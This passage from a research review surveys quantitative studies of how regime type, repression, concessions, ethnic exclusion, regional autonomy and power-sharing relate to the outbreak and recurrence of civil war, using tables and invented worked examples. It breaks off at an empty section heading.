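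Hegre and his co-authors tried to separate the effect of political change from that of being an intermediate regime, or anocracy. They found that change was associated with more violence whether a country became more democratic or more autocratic. But anocracies remained the most prone to civil war even after they had time to settle, so change did not explain all of their risk. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* finds that the risk is greatest in an anocracy's early years. These findings are compatible if the risk falls as an anocracy ages but stays above that of other regimes.

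Krishnarajan and colleagues report that a 2010 study by Lars-Erik Cederman, Simon Hug and Lutz Krebs found that moves towards democracy are more likely to lead to civil war than moves towards autocracy. Krishnarajan and colleagues found largely the same result with V-Dem data but did not publish the estimates.

Democratisation might raise the risk of civil war more than political change in general does, for several reasons. The incumbent has a reason to cheat in a first competitive election, and the loser can dispute the result. In a winner-takes-all system, a minority that expects to lose every election may think it has a better chance by fighting. Politicians may stir up nationalism to win over newly mobilised voters. Early reforms are usually partial, so they encourage demands for more. People also get angry when officials don't deliver promised reforms, as Finkel and Gehlbach describe.

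But rulers may also democratise because they already fear a revolt. Krishnarajan and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who treat democratisation as a concession that elites make for this reason. If war follows, the rulers may have been right to be afraid, and their concession may have come too late or been too small. Country-level data on regime change can't distinguish this from a case in which the opening itself caused the war.

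### Denying rights and denying them to one group

Jakobsen and de Soysa (2009), in *Give Me Liberty, or Give Me Death!*, measured repression more directly, as the extent to which states denied people social, political and economic rights between 1981 and 2004. They found that this denial had no direct effect on the outbreak of civil war. Countries with high ethnic fractionalisation, usually measured as the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups, had a higher risk of civil war, but in these countries denying people rights reduced the risk. The pattern held for conflicts with 25 to 1,000 deaths and for larger ones.

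Jakobsen and de Soysa think this shows that rebellion depends more on the opportunity to mobilise than on ethnic grievances. The finding does not prove that repression works.

A government that can enforce bans on parties and meetings across a diverse country probably also has a strong army and police force, and that strength may be what deters rebels. The repression measured here is the denial of rights, so the result may not extend to torture or killing.

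Goldstone and colleagues' results on discrimination point the other way. Countries where the state severely discriminated against at least one minority, politically or economically, had about 3.2 times the odds of civil war, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.6. Both findings could be right, since restrictions on everyone make it harder for anyone to organise, while discrimination gives one group a particular reason to rebel. Country-level data can't settle this, which is one reason researchers turned to data on the exclusion of individual ethnic groups.

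### Opponents who work within the law

O'Regan tested whether a strong civil society, meaning voluntary organisations independent of the state, makes civil war less likely. He added V-Dem's measures of civil society to Goldstone and colleagues' model. He found no clear link between the outbreak of war and the level of participation, the size of organisations, or the inclusion of women, which he used as a rough proxy for diverse membership.

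The political aims and methods of these organisations mattered more. Movements that wanted to change the political system were associated with a higher risk of war, but the risk was much lower where they worked mostly through legal channels, and also lower where they combined legal methods with protest and disobedience.

O'Regan's estimated probability of war fell from 34% at the lowest score for reliance on legal means to 1.1% at the highest. About a quarter of the observations in his sample are outbreaks of war, so these figures overstate the annual risk for an ordinary country. If the true rate of outbreak is 2% a year, they become roughly 3% and less than 0.1%. The comparison also covers more than four standard deviations of the score, a far larger change than most governments could expect to achieve.

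A version of Vreeland's problem also applies here. A movement that works through courts and elections has, by definition, not taken up arms, so the score partly measures the absence of rebellion. O'Regan reduced this problem by generally using scores from two years before each war, but a movement on its way to war may already have given up on legal politics by then.

### Why a regime score is a poor measure of a concession

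A regime score describes a whole country, but governments usually make concessions to particular people. An amnesty, a land grant or a ceasefire with one armed group can leave the score unchanged. The score can also change when nobody has conceded anything, for instance after a coup or a foreign invasion.

Even when a score reflects a concession, it may not show what the government gave. Goldstone and colleagues classify both apartheid South Africa and Jordan as partial autocracies, though South Africa excluded most of its people from politics while Jordan kept only its top office off limits. A code for factionalism also depends partly on the opposition, so a government could make a generous offer and its regime could still be coded as factional because its opponents refused to compromise.

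Scores are least informative about autocracies. Fjelde (2008), in *Non-Democratic Governance and the Onset of Civil War, 1972–2003*, objects that a single scale captures little of the variety among non-democratic regimes. *Generals, Dictators, and Kings* (2010) argues that these regimes differ in their capacity to control opponents by force and to co-opt rivals. Co-opting a rival, for example with a ministry or a government contract, is a form of accommodation. Two autocracies with the same score may therefore treat their opponents in opposite ways, so the inverted U can't show whether harsh autocracies have few civil wars because they frighten their opponents or because they co-opt them.

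## How protesters and rebels respond to concessions and force

A government may shoot at marchers and dismiss an unpopular minister in the same week. Researchers use event data to find out what its opponents do the following week.

The early studies of repression contradicted each other. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* cites Hibbs (1973), who found that repression reduced protest; Muller and Opp (1986), who found that it increased protest; and Muller and Weede (1990), who found an inverted U, with dissent highest at intermediate levels of repression.

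Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, faulted studies that treated dissent as a reaction to repression. He assumed that an opposition group chooses between violent and nonviolent methods by weighing what each achieves against its drawbacks, and he derived three propositions. When a government represses nonviolent activity more, the group does less of it and turns more to violence. Whether the group's total activity rises or falls depends on how the government accommodates it. Consistent policies of accommodation and repression reduce dissent, while inconsistent ones increase it.

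### Why a group might switch to violence

An invented example illustrates the first two propositions. A group has 100 units of money and effort to use. A protest takes 2 units and yields 3 units of influence over the government, while an attack takes 5 and yields 6. Protest yields more influence per unit, so the group stages 50 protests.

The police then start arresting marchers, so each protest now takes 3 units of the group's resources. Attacks now give more influence per unit of resources, so the group switches to 20 attacks, a change called tactical substitution. If the government later starts making concessions to peaceful protesters, so that each protest yields 4 units of influence, the group goes back to protesting.

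| Situation | Influence per unit spent on protest | Influence per unit spent on attacks | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repression | 1.50 | 1.20 | 50 protests |
| After repression | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20 attacks |
| After repression and a concession | 1.33 | 1.20 | 33 protests |

Repression cut the number of acts from 50 to 20, so a researcher who counted every act of dissent equally would think it had worked, while one who counted only attacks would think it had failed. They would reach the opposite conclusions about the concession, because it ended the attacks but raised the total from 20 acts to 33.

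The group switches to violence only if a protest requires more than 2.5 units. If the arrests had raised this to 2.4 units, the group would have staged 41 protests and no attacks. Mild repression can therefore reduce dissent without causing violence, as long as peaceful methods still work better than attacks.

The group's response also depends on which behaviour the government punishes or rewards. If the government had punished only attacks, the group would have carried on with its 50 protests. If it had made concessions only after attacks, and so raised the yield of an attack from 6 to 8, the group would have chosen violence even if the government had not repressed protest.

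The example gives the group a fixed budget, but in Lichbach's model, as *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* describes it, the group has a fixed goal and tries to reach it with the fewest resources. A group that insisted on 150 units of influence would respond to the arrests with 25 attacks, which would require another 25 units of resources.

Lichbach's model doesn't explain why a government would provoke protesters into switching to attacks. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* points out that a government has strong reasons to learn that repressing protest can lead to attacks, and to consider this before it sends in the police.

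### Whether protesters become rebels

Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested the idea of substitution with data on sequences of events. The sequence matters because yearly totals don't show whether attacks came before or after crackdowns. Moore's results supported Lichbach, since dissidents responded to repression by switching from nonviolence to violence or from violence to nonviolence. They did not support Dipak Gupta's rival theory that the response depends on the type of regime.

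START (2012), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed evidence about violent extremist groups and also concluded that state coercion mostly increases violence or makes groups change tactics. It made an exception for consistently brutal autocracies and gave Burma, Zimbabwe and North Korea as examples of successful deterrence.

Burma, now Myanmar, has since become a poor example of repression working. The army seized power in February 2021 and brutally suppressed the protests that followed. Rød and Weidmann (2023), in *From bad to worse?*, report that many protesters then came to believe they had to fight the regime. So repression can seem to work for years before a rebellion begins.

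A group that moves from marches to occasional attacks has not yet started a rebellion. Rød and Weidmann studied armed conflict directly, using data on autocracies from 2003 to 2014. They divided these countries into squares about 50 km across and tracked each square monthly, excluding places with fighting in the previous two years, which left about 4.1 million observations. They checked whether protests in one month were followed by fighting between the government and an armed group in the next.

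Protests preceded more fighting only where security forces had used violence against the protesters. Three such protests raised the chance of armed conflict in the same square by about one percentage point. That is a large increase, because fewer than one in a thousand observations had any armed conflict. The results for the number of armed events are harder to interpret. They write that 15 more repressed protests would lead to one more event, but their coefficient of 0.007 events per protest implies that it would take about 140.

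Tactical substitution explains only a small part of this pattern. Rød and Weidmann identified the armed groups that fought within six months of a protest in the same place. Groups that were at least two years old at the time of the protests carried out half of the violence. Only two groups clearly grew out of the protests, the rebels in Libya and Syria in 2011.

Existing rebels can benefit from a crackdown on protesters. The government may move soldiers and police to the protests, leaving other targets exposed. Rebels can point to the dead protesters as proof that peaceful methods are useless. They also compete with the protest movement for recruits, money and attention, so a large protest gives them a reason to act. A deal with the protesters might not stop these rebels from fighting, because they were never part of the protest.

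But counting groups understates the importance of protesters who take up arms. Although there were only two such groups, one of them fought in Syria, in a war far larger than a minor insurgency.

The link between repression and fighting may also be partly due to selection. A government may be more likely to shoot at protesters when it already believes a revolt is close. Rød and Weidmann compared each place with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences such as difficult terrain, but not of a local threat that grew in the weeks before the protest.

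### Responses over days, months and years

Studies that measure responses within days can reach different conclusions from those that measure them over a year. *The Dynamic Relationship between Protest and Repression* (Carey 2006) used daily data from nine countries in Latin America and Africa from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. It used vector autoregression to estimate how each side's behaviour depends on what both sides did on earlier days. In most cases where protest led to repression, repression also led to more protest.

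The responses were strongest in the first one to four days, so monthly or yearly totals combine actions with the responses to them. If a march brings a crackdown the next day and the streets are then quiet for three weeks, the monthly figures still show protest and repression together. Carey also found that cooperation by the state led to cooperation by dissidents, and vice versa, but these links were weaker.

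Repression does not always lead to more protest. Schrodt and Yilmaz analysed event data on several Middle Eastern conflicts and found strong evidence that repression followed dissent, but they found clear evidence that protest followed repression only for Palestinian Islamist groups. They could not analyse Jordan and Kuwait properly because the news agency they relied on covered those countries too thinly.

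Iran is the best-known case of a delayed response. On 8 September 1978, security forces shot and killed many protesters in Tehran. Larger protests and a wave of strikes followed, as Shadmehr and Boleslavsky recount, and the monarchy fell the next year. In a 1996 article on the year before the Shah left the country, Karen Rasler found that repression reduced protest in the short term but increased it in the long term, as protest spread to new places.

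Moore tested this theory on his own data and found no support for it. Rasler's study covers a revolution that succeeded, so it can show how repression backfired in Iran but not how often it backfires in general. If a government crushed a movement after a few weeks, there would be no year of growing protest to study.

*Persistent Challengers* (2015) follows groups in Latin America for twelve months after a protest or other challenge to see whether they mounted another one. It reports no strong evidence that repression had a direct and consistent effect on whether they did. Repression may make little difference, or it may deter some groups and provoke others. Its severity might also matter, since *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* argues that moderate government violence increases opposition and extreme violence reduces it.

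### What protesters do after a concession

Many researchers have treated a concession as the end of a protest without checking what happened next. In *State Concessions and Protest Mobilization in Authoritarian Regimes*, Leuschner and Hellmeier (2024) examined what followed concessions in 18 autocracies between 1991 and 2012. They used the NAVCO 3 dataset, which records how the government responded to each protest. They grouped 2,587 protests into 1,194 episodes, counting a protest as part of the same episode if it took place within seven days of the last one and in the same grid square, about 55 km across.

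A concession raised the number of protests in the same place over the following week by about 40%, after controls for features such as protest size, violence and demands. The absolute increase is small. Without controls, the model predicts about 0.27 protests in the week after a protest that won no concession, so a 40% increase means roughly one extra protest for every nine or ten concessions.

Leuschner and Hellmeier suggest two reasons why protesters might continue after a concession. Autocracies suppress independent organisations, so people discover what they have in common only after a protest has begun, and their demands then grow. Protesters also face the commitment problem, because they can't be sure that the government will keep its word, and it is easier to stay in the streets than to bring everyone back later.

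They illustrate both reasons with Hong Kong in 2019. Protesters first demanded that the government withdraw a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. By the time it did, they had five demands, including popular elections and an investigation of police violence. Many also feared that the bill would return. They had good reason to, since the security law of 2020 did allow extradition to the mainland.

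Most of the "concessions" in the data are very small. Leuschner and Hellmeier count four kinds of response as concessions: full acceptance of the demands, a material step towards cooperation, a conciliatory statement, and a neutral response such as asking a third party to help. Neutral responses are the most common, and governments fully accepted the demands in fewer than 2% of protests. The other three kinds are too rare for reliable separate estimates, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of what happens when a government gives protesters what they asked for.

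Governments may also concede to protests they expect to last. In a separate dataset, protests that won a concession lasted almost seven days on average, and those that didn't lasted two. Even if concessions had no effect, this gap could appear if governments take several days to respond, because shorter protests would end before then.

To reduce this problem, Leuschner and Hellmeier also compared the change in protest after the first concession in an episode with the change over the same period where there was no concession. They estimated that a concession led to about one extra protest a week. After they added controls, the estimate fell to 0.38, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.79, so it no longer clearly excludes zero. They say this estimate is similar in size to those in their main models, but the similarity is weak support because this estimate measures a number of protests,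 while the main coefficients measure changes in a logarithm.

A survey experiment avoids the problem that governments choose when to concede. In *The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026), 2,427 people in Argentina read about an imaginary protest against a bill. Some read that the government had ignored the protest, and others that it had conceded partly or completely. They then rated their emotions and how likely they were to join the next protest.

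Both partial and full concessions made people less angry, and less angry people were less willing to protest. But a partial concession also made people more willing to protest than their level of anger would predict, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that a partial concession reduces protest overall. Ignoring the protest reduced both anger and hope, and people with less of either were less willing to protest again.

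These results are compatible with Leuschner and Hellmeier's. Argentina is a democracy, and voters there can punish a government that breaks its promises. Participants in the experiment also reported only what they might do after an imaginary protest in which the police did not intervene. The experiment randomised the government's response but not people's anger, so it can't prove that the fall in anger caused the fall in willingness to protest.

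Concessions may also look more effective than they are if they go to groups that are easy to satisfy. *Contentious Challenges and Government Responses in Latin America* (2009) compares how seven governments responded to 827 challenges. Groups were more likely to win concessions if they made limited demands and used hunger strikes or nonviolent occupations. Violent challenges were ineffective and tended to bring repression. A group with limited demands has less reason to continue after it wins, so simply comparing groups that won concessions with groups that didn't would overstate the effect of the concessions.

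Studies of single countries have also reached different results. Leuschner and Hellmeier cite work on Kyrgyzstan which found that concessions prevented protest from spreading even when they were unrelated to the original complaint. They cite another study, of the Zapatista protests in Mexico, that found no increase in protest after procedural concessions.

### Concessions and violence

More marches after a concession do not necessarily mean more attacks. In the most relevant event-data study of violence, Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) compared Israel's repressive and conciliatory actions towards Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Repressive actions either had no relationship with later terrorist attacks or preceded an increase in them. Conciliatory actions generally preceded a decrease, although this depended on the period.

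Dugan and Chenoweth argue that a government should increase the rewards for abstaining from terrorism as well as the penalties for committing it. In the worked example, the concession made peaceful protest more rewarding than attacks. But Israel may have been more willing to make conciliatory gestures when violence was already falling, and a decline in terrorist attacks is not the same as a lower risk of civil war.

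Internally divided groups, however, tended to react more violently to concessions in a 2011 study by Kathleen Cunningham, which Leuschner and Hellmeier cite. This finding fits Bueno de Mesquita's model, in which moderates accept a deal and leave extremists in control of the rest of the movement.

### Mixed and inconsistent policies

Rasler found that the Shah's mixture of concessions and force in his last year in power increased opposition activity. This fits Lichbach's third proposition, that inconsistent policies increase dissent. But governments can combine concessions and force in very different ways. One might arrest protesters one week and negotiate with them the next, while another might negotiate with peaceful protesters throughout and arrest only those who carry out attacks.

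In the worked example, the second policy would keep the group peaceful. It is consistent, since the group always knows which behaviour will bring a reward and which will bring punishment. Yet a dataset that records only whether a government used both concessions and force in a given month would put the two policies in the same category. *Contentious Challenges and Government Responses in Latin America* does better because it records whether a government used both against the same challenge.

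Inconsistent policy may also result from dissent. Moore (2000), in *The Repression of Dissent*, argues that when protest follows either force or accommodation, governments tend to switch to the other. His evidence from Peru and Sri Lanka between 1955 and 1991 fits this account.

Suppose a government changes its method every week that protest continues. It will never change course against a movement that gives up after one week, but it will change course nine times against a movement that lasts ten. Longer protest will then coincide with less consistent policy, even if the inconsistency had no effect on anyone. A proper test of Lichbach's proposition would require policy changes caused by something other than the protest, such as a minister's illness or pressure from a foreign ally.

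### One finding or several

Studies of how concessions and repression affect conflict measure different outcomes. Leuschner and Hellmeier measured increases in protest within a week, Rasler measured the spread of protest over months, and Rød and Weidmann measured armed conflict. The common summary that both concessions and repression can escalate a conflict combines these separate findings. The evidence that violent repression precedes armed conflict is stronger than the evidence that concessions cause further protest, and neither result shows that concessions to protesters lead to rebellion.

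Rød and Weidmann found no measurable link between protests that security forces did not attack and later fighting. If that holds more generally, a concession that brings people back into the streets raises the risk of armed conflict mainly when the government then uses violence against them. This evidence doesn't settle the matter, because Rød and Weidmann put protests that won concessions in the same category as protests that the government ignored.

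## Including, excluding and granting autonomy to ethnic groups

Most of the concessions in the protest data were small. Cabinet seats and regional parliaments are much larger concessions, and governments often give them to the leaders of an ethnic group. To test whether these concessions prevent rebellion, researchers need data on the groups themselves.

Early statistical studies mostly measured ethnicity by the makeup of a country's population, for instance its ethnic fractionalisation. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, object that such measures ignore who governs. Two countries with the same mix of peoples get the same score, even if a broad coalition governs one and a single group controls the other. Wimmer, Cederman and Min (2009) compared states by who held power and found that those that excluded large parts of the population on ethnic grounds faced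 more rebellions, while highly diverse societies were not more prone to conflict.

An older dataset, Minorities at Risk, tracked individual groups but mostly left out those in power, so researchers who used it had few included groups to compare with the excluded ones. It was also poorly suited to countries such as Chad, Afghanistan and Liberia, where a persecuted minority in one decade could be the ruling elite in the next.

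### What the coders record

The Ethnic Power Relations dataset drew on nearly a hundred country experts. It includes a group if a political organisation claims to represent that group in national politics, or if the state discriminates against it politically. The experts judge each group's access to executive power, which means the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army. In a military dictatorship, for example, they look mainly at who controls the army.

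By definition, groups that govern alone can't rebel against the state, so the statistical models leave them out. The table gives the figures for the other groups from 1946 to 2005. A group-year is one group observed for one year.

| Position of the group | Group-years | Outbreaks of conflict | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in central government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in central government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
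| Regional autonomy only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power, but no deliberate discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Deliberate discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Has declared its territory independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

The last row is poor evidence about exclusion because every group in it becomes involved in violence at some point. Without those groups, the yearly rate is 0.57% for groups outside the central government and 0.33% for groups that share power in it. The gap widens when Cederman, Wimmer and Min control for income, population, group size and past conflict, and they find that excluded groups are about three times as likely to rebel. Their coefficient of 1.21 gives an odds ratio of 3.4, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.7.

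Even the higher risk is small for any one group, but a government may exclude many groups at once. If ten groups each had a 0.6% yearly risk of rebelling, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one rebellion in a given year would be about 5.8%. At 0.2% each, it would be about 2%.

A recent loss of power is more strongly associated with conflict than exclusion itself is. Groups whose status had fallen in the previous two years were about 5.3 times as likely to rebel. In their 2013 book, Lars-Erik Cederman, Kristian Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug also found many more civil wars in the two years after such a loss. Cederman, Wimmer and Min attribute this to anger, which leaders can use to mobilise people to get back what they lost. The commitment problem is another possible explanation, because a government that has just broken one arrangement will struggle to convince the group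 that it would keep another.

But a government may also throw a group out of the cabinet because it suspects the group's leaders of planning a revolt. The coders recorded each group's status before the outbreak, so they didn't mistake a demotion during a war for one that came before it, but this doesn't rule out cases where the plot came before the demotion.

These results also depend on the low threshold of 25 deaths. Only about half of the conflicts reached 1,000 deaths in a year.

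### Sharing power and the risk of a coup

Bringing a rival group into government gives its leaders access to the army, the treasury and the capital. In a 2011 article on Africa, Philip Roessler argued that including rivals therefore raises the risk of a coup, even though it lowers the risk of civil war, and that many rulers choose exclusion because a coup is the more immediate threat to them.

A ruler may be more likely to stay in office by excluding ethnic rivals, even when including them would make civil war less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exclusion brings a 2% yearly risk of a successful coup and a 3% risk of civil war, while inclusion brings a 4% risk of a coup and a 1% risk of civil war. If a successful coup always removes the ruler but a civil war does so only one time in five, the yearly risk of losing office is 2.6% with exclusion and 4.2% with inclusion.

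The group data contain only 27 conflicts fought in the name of groups that shared power. Ten were secessionist, and these typically involved radical splinter groups that disliked the deal, such as the United Liberation Front of Assam in India. The other 17 were struggles over the central government. The group had lost status within the previous two years in only two of those 17, and both were coups. In Togo, President Eyadéma agreed under pressure to share power in 1991, and he and his allies in the army launched a coup against the deal later that year. In Cameroon, a coup attempt in 1984 followed the transfer of power from a Fulani-dominated government to one under Paul Biya.

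In Togo, those who had made the concession took up arms. Power-sharing gives one group offices that another held, so a government that includes an excluded group may demote another. Wimmer and colleagues also found that violent infighting became more likely when many competing elites shared power.

The conflict data count a coup only if at least 25 people died. Bloodless coups are missing, so the low conflict rates for groups in government understate the danger that inclusion poses to a ruler. Selection also complicates the comparison, because governments may either include the groups they fear most or keep them out. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* models this choice and still finds that sharing power reduces conflict.

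### Autonomy before and after a first war

Regional autonomy lets a group govern its own area without giving it a share of central power. Its critics point to the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which broke up largely along the borders of their ethnic regions. They argue that a regional government strengthens separate identities and gives separatists resources to use against the state.

Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015) reply in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* that critics have concentrated on places that had already turned violent. Their own study compares ethnic groups worldwide from 1946 to 2009 and counts only conflicts over territory.

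| Position of the group | Group-years | Outbreaks | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In central government, no autonomy | 6,291 | 3 | 0.05% |
| In central government, with autonomy | 1,635 | 10 | 0.61% |
| Outside central government, with autonomy | 5,073 | 23 | 0.45% |
| Outside central government, no autonomy | 10,490 | 100 | 0.95% |

Among groups outside the central government, those with autonomy rebelled about half as often as those without it. Autonomy was associated with more than ten times as much rebellion among groups inside the government, although this figure is based on only 13 outbreaks. Autonomy may not have caused the difference, because governments tend to grant it to groups that live in one region and want to run that region, and those groups are also the most likely to fight over territory.

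These counts mix groups that had fought before with groups that hadn't. Cederman, Hug and colleagues separated the two and found that autonomy and a share of central power each reduced the risk of a first conflict. After a first conflict, autonomy alone did not clearly reduce the risk of another, but it was more effective when the group also had a share of central power. An analysis based on differences between French and British colonial rule suggested that simple comparisons understate the benefit of autonomy.

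War could weaken the effect of autonomy. People who have lost relatives may not trust a government that keeps control of the army. Armed networks also survive, and a regional administration can supply them with money and jobs. India created the states of Nagaland in 1963 and Manipur in 1972, but armed groups in both raised their demands and kept fighting. Nigeria, by contrast, declared a general amnesty after the Biafran war and brought Igbos back into the civil service. More than forty years later, war had not broken out again between the same sides.

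Ethiopia is a weaker example. Cederman, Hug and colleagues cite the Tigrayan front's rise to power as a success for inclusion, but the front and the federal government went to war in 2020, after the front had lost its dominant position in that government. The war fits the finding about lost power better than a claim that inclusion brings lasting peace.

Selection could also explain the contrast between first and later wars. If early autonomy satisfies the groups that are easiest to satisfy, the groups that go on to fight will be harder to satisfy. Autonomy will then appear less effective at preventing later wars, even if the first war didn't change how groups respond to it.

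Autonomy may also shift violence to conflicts within the region. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* describes how it can create disputes over who controls the new regional government and its money, and recommends combining autonomy with an inclusive central government. According to Juon's *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?*, autonomy makes ethnic mobilisation more likely during regime changes, and violence follows where the government doesn't respond with concessions.

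### Taking autonomy away

Defenders of autonomy argue that the attempt to centralise power did more to cause the war in Yugoslavia than autonomy did. They point to Kosovo, where open conflict followed a few years after Slobodan Milošević's government revoked its autonomy.

Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, examined how losing autonomy affected first which groups began to make peaceful demands for self-rule, and then which of those demands turned violent. Separating these steps matters because about 90% of the 464 movements in their full dataset began peacefully, and two thirds never became violent. The table gives yearly rates before controls.

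| Position of the group | Begins a peaceful demand | Existing demand turns violent for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Lost autonomy in the past two years | 7.6% (13 of 171) | 14.0% (6 of 43) |
| No such recent loss | 0.8% (179 of 23,516) | 1.5% (71 of 4,728) |
| Outside central government | 1.0% (157 of 15,160) | 1.8% (66 of 3,683) |
| In central government | 0.4% (35 of 8,527) | 1.0% (11 of 1,088) |

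With controls, a recent loss of autonomy still raised the yearly chance of a new demand from 0.8% to about 7%. Exclusion from central government was less strongly linked to new demands, perhaps because excluded groups often want a place in that government instead of self-rule. But exclusion was robustly linked to escalation. Germann and Sambanis suggest that a group with no one in government has less to gain from peaceful methods, which is also the reasoning behind tactical substitution.

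Losses of autonomy as far back as 1800 were associated with new demands, but only recent losses were associated with escalation. The measure includes losses from conquest and border changes as well as from decisions by the current government. There are also few recent cases. If two of the six escalations had not happened, the escalation rate would fall from 14% to 9%, still about six times the rate for other groups.

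A group that has never had autonomy may resent the government but lack officials, a budget or a regional assembly to organise through. A group with autonomy has these things but could lose them by rebelling. If the government revokes that autonomy, the group may still have much of the organisation and now has a new grievance.

An invented example shows what this could mean for a government that is unsure whether it will keep its promise. Suppose an excluded group has a 1% yearly risk of rebellion without autonomy, 0.5% with it, and 5% in each of the two years after losing it. Over ten years, the yearly risks add up to 10 percentage points if the government never grants autonomy, 5 if it grants and keeps it, and 14 if it grants it for eight years and then revokes it. At these rates, autonomy would have to last 16 years before the risk it prevented equalled the extra risk from revoking it.

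Some governments probably revoke autonomy because they already expect the region to secede, so the true effect of revocation may be smaller than estimated.

### The fear of setting a precedent

A government may refuse one group even a minor concession to deter other groups from making demands. Barbara Walter argued in 2006 that this explains why states fight some separatists and accommodate others. In her data, governments were less likely to accommodate a separatist movement if the country contained more ethnic groups that might make demands later.

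Wucherpfennig's model includes this motive as a benefit, r, that the government gains from fighting an excluded group. This benefit lowers the government's maximum offer from p + b to p + b − r. In the earlier $100 example, the maximum was $70, and a $25 gain from deterrence would lower it to $45. If the gain were more than $40, the maximum would fall below the $30 that the rebels could expect from war, and no deal would be possible.

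The argument assumes that a concession to one group encourages others. Erika Forsberg tested this in 2013 and found no evidence that territorial concessions to separatists set off new separatist conflicts. Both findings could be right if governments fear a chain of demands that rarely follows. But governments may concede mainly where they think the risk of imitation is low, in which case Forsberg's result would not show that concessions are safe elsewhere.

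Incomplete lists of separatist movements make Walter's argument harder to test. If a list omits quiet movements that a government satisfied early, states with many ethnic groups could look less willing to compromise than they are. Sambanis, Germann and Andreas Schädel published a fuller list in 2018 and used it to test her theory. Their list contains about three times as many separatist conflicts as two other well-known datasets, and a much larger share of its conflicts stayed peaceful.

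Germann and Sambanis's later results offer an indirect test of whether refusing one group deters the rest. If it does, groups in countries with many potential challengers should make fewer demands. In their main model, each additional ethnic group in a country was associated with about 3% lower odds that any one group would begin a peaceful demand. The association disappeared when they compared each country only with itself over time, but the number of groups in a country changes little, so that comparison relies on little variation. Countries with many groups also tend to have smaller ones, which may make fewer demands whatever the government does.

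### Concessions to divided movements

Governments often negotiate with several organisations that claim to speak for the same people. In 1996, the Moro National Liberation Front accepted an autonomy agreement for the Moro people of the southern Philippines, but the more radical Moro Islamic Liberation Front rejected it and kept fighting.

Suppose each organisation in a movement has an 80% chance of accepting an offer. A united movement then has a 20% chance of rejecting it. If five organisations decide independently, the chance that at least one rejects it is 67%. Even a small group that holds out can carry out attacks that make the government withdraw its offer.

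In a 2011 study, Kathleen Cunningham found that divided movements tend to react more violently to concessions, and that governments concede to them more often, perhaps to strengthen the moderates. Governments may therefore make many of their concessions where a single deal is least likely to end the dispute, which would make concessions in general look less effective than they are with united movements.

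### Killing civilians because of their ethnicity

Some governments respond to an ethnic group's demands by attacking its civilians. In *Civilian Victimization and Ethnic Civil War* (2019), Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues studied cases between 1989 and 2013 in which state forces killed unarmed people because of their ethnic identity rather than their actions. Such killings are a much narrower category than repression in general.

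For groups with no earlier conflict, such killings raised the estimated chance that a conflict with at least 25 deaths would begin the following year from 0.9% to 4.6%. For groups that had fought before, the chance was 2.3% without the killings and 2.1% with them.

Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues think the difference comes from recruitment. Killings make people angry and afraid, and people who could be killed even if they stay out of the fighting may feel safer with the rebels. These recruits help a new armed group a lot, while an established one may already have enough fighters. After the anti-Tamil riots in Sri Lanka in 1983, in which thousands of civilians died, many small Tamil armed groups grew quickly. The Tamil Tigers, who later dominated the rebellion, limited how many recruits they accepted.

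State violence may also prolong a war that has already begun. In conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths a year, the chance of staying at that level was 20.5% after ethnic killings and 14.7% otherwise, but the uncertainty interval for this difference just included zero. In smaller conflicts, the killings had no clear effect once the analysis separated first conflicts from later ones.

Cederman, Schubiger and colleagues say they can't rule out that a government chooses its victims from a group it already expects to rebel. They also accept that extreme violence can sometimes suppress a rebellion, and again cite Sri Lanka, where the killings of 1983 helped to start a war that the state later ended by force.

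## How long power-sharing settlements last

Civil wars now end most often in negotiated settlements, according to *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis 2020), though Sri Lanka's ended in a government victory. Most negotiated settlements guarantee the former rebels a share of power.

Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, followed 65 settlements from 1989 to 2006 in Africa and Asia for up to five years each. War between the signatories resumed after 32 of them, and almost three quarters of these failures came within a year. So more than a third of the settlements failed in their first year, and the survivors then failed at about 5 or 6% a year. The rate may have dropped because the weakest settlements failed first, so the drop doesn't prove that peace grows stronger with time.

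### Four ways to share power

*Power Sharing and the Rule of Law* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2019) divides power-sharing into four dimensions. Agreements in Sierra Leone and Sudan provide examples.

| Dimension | What the former enemies share or divide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Cabinet posts, seats in parliament or civil service jobs | Sierra Leone's 1999 Lomé agreement brought the rebels into the cabinet |
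| Military | Posts in the army and police, or (rarely) the right to keep separate forces | Sierra Leone took many former fighters into its army |
| Territorial | Powers of regional governments | Sudan's 2005 agreement gave the south autonomy |
| Economic | Natural resources and other state wealth | Sudan's agreement also divided the revenue from southern oil |

The dimensions of power-sharing can overlap. The Lomé agreement put the rebel leader, Foday Sankoh, in charge of a commission for diamonds and other minerals. Hartzell and Hoddie treat a government post that controls state resources as economic power-sharing, but another researcher could count Sankoh's appointment as political.

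Researchers also disagree about which wars ended in power-sharing. Sambanis notes that Fearon and Laitin counted 9 cases since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie counted over 30 in a similar period. Fearon and Laitin gave more weight to whether the rebels had gained control of the central government or their region than to whether the two sides had signed a settlement. Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky reviewed the same conflicts as Hartzell and Hoddie, extended the period to 2010 and found 53 cases.

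### Counting the dimensions

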